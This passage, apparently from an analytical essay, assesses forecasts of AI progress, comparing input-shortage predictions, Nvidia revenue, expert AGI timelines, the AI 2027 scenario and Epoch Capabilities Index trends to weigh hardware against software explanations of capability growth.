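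Most forecasts of inputs were too cautious. Packaging, memory and electricity did run short, but suppliers expanded faster than expected, and developers found other kinds of training data. The text forecast shows most clearly why a shortage of one input is a poor basis for predicting when progress will end. Llama 4 Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, more than the top of the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text (17 trillion words, or about 23 trillion tokens). Not all of Behemoth's training data was high-quality text, so the researchers may have estimated the stock correctly but overestimated how much it mattered.

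Nvidia's revenue is an early test of Erdil's forecast. When he wrote, its annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion each quarter. In the year to July 2026 it rose by about $50 billion each quarter, according to figures in Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). If revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach his $20 trillion threshold in 2032, as in the no-slowdown case that he thought unlikely. But fifteen months of fast growth can't rule out a later slowdown, and his forecast covered decades.

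A 2026 report on the future of AI research by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, also concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in capabilities. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That standard is high enough that experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be roughly right about AGI.

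*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction on most measures. It predicted that AI would complete 11-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by July 2026, while METR measured about three hours for Mythos Preview. But if METR's central estimate is right, the scenario predicted one important measure, the speed-up from AI, too late. People who predicted that AI progress was about to stall have so far done worse. Wiblin notes that they have been wrong repeatedly since 2022, each time for a different reason. But the limits that Epoch AI and EPRI estimated for 2030 are still untested.

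### Why steady progress fits both views

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily since reasoning models appeared, by 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, horizons would double about every four months, which is consistent with METR's recent data. A linear rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

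Inputs have grown rapidly over the same period. If a company's spending triples each year while the index gains 14 points a year, each point costs three times as much as the year before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Noahpinion summarises, see this as a sign of diminishing returns. The software camp can reply that the index is still rising and that spending has so far grown fast enough to sustain the gains.

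Suppose that hardware contributes 4 points of the index's 14-point annual rise and software contributes 10. The index would rise at the same rate if hardware contributed 10 and software 4, so the two accounts predict different results only when the growth of one input changes. If hardware growth halved on a logarithmic scale, the index would rise 12 points a year in the first case and 9 in the second. If software growth halved instead, the index would rise 9 points a year in the first case and 12 in the second. Data from years in which hardware, spending and software all grew steadily can't show which account is right.

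GPT-5 is a partial exception. Epoch AI found that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet its score of 150 was on the existing trend. Progress evidently doesn't require a larger final training run every time. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was growing quickly, so we can't tell from GPT-5 what would have happened without more hardware.

METR's study of Anthropic is stronger evidence for the software camp, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because the score is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and the clearest acceleration appears in unreleased models. Zvi writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that the details could help other companies speed up too.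 He also says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. Tadepalli's objection about experimental compute is also unresolved.

Hardware growth will probably slow around 2028, and the slowdown would be a much better test. If capabilities kept improving at the old rate for a year or two after that, Erdil's and Naam's position would be much harder to defend. If the index slowed along with hardware even though laboratories had many more AI researchers, Davidson and the AI Futures Project would have to give compute a larger role. The AI Futures Project's forecast date of 2027 falls before most of the slowdown, so if the Superhuman AI Researcher has not arrived by the end of 2028, a shortage of compute will only partly explain why.
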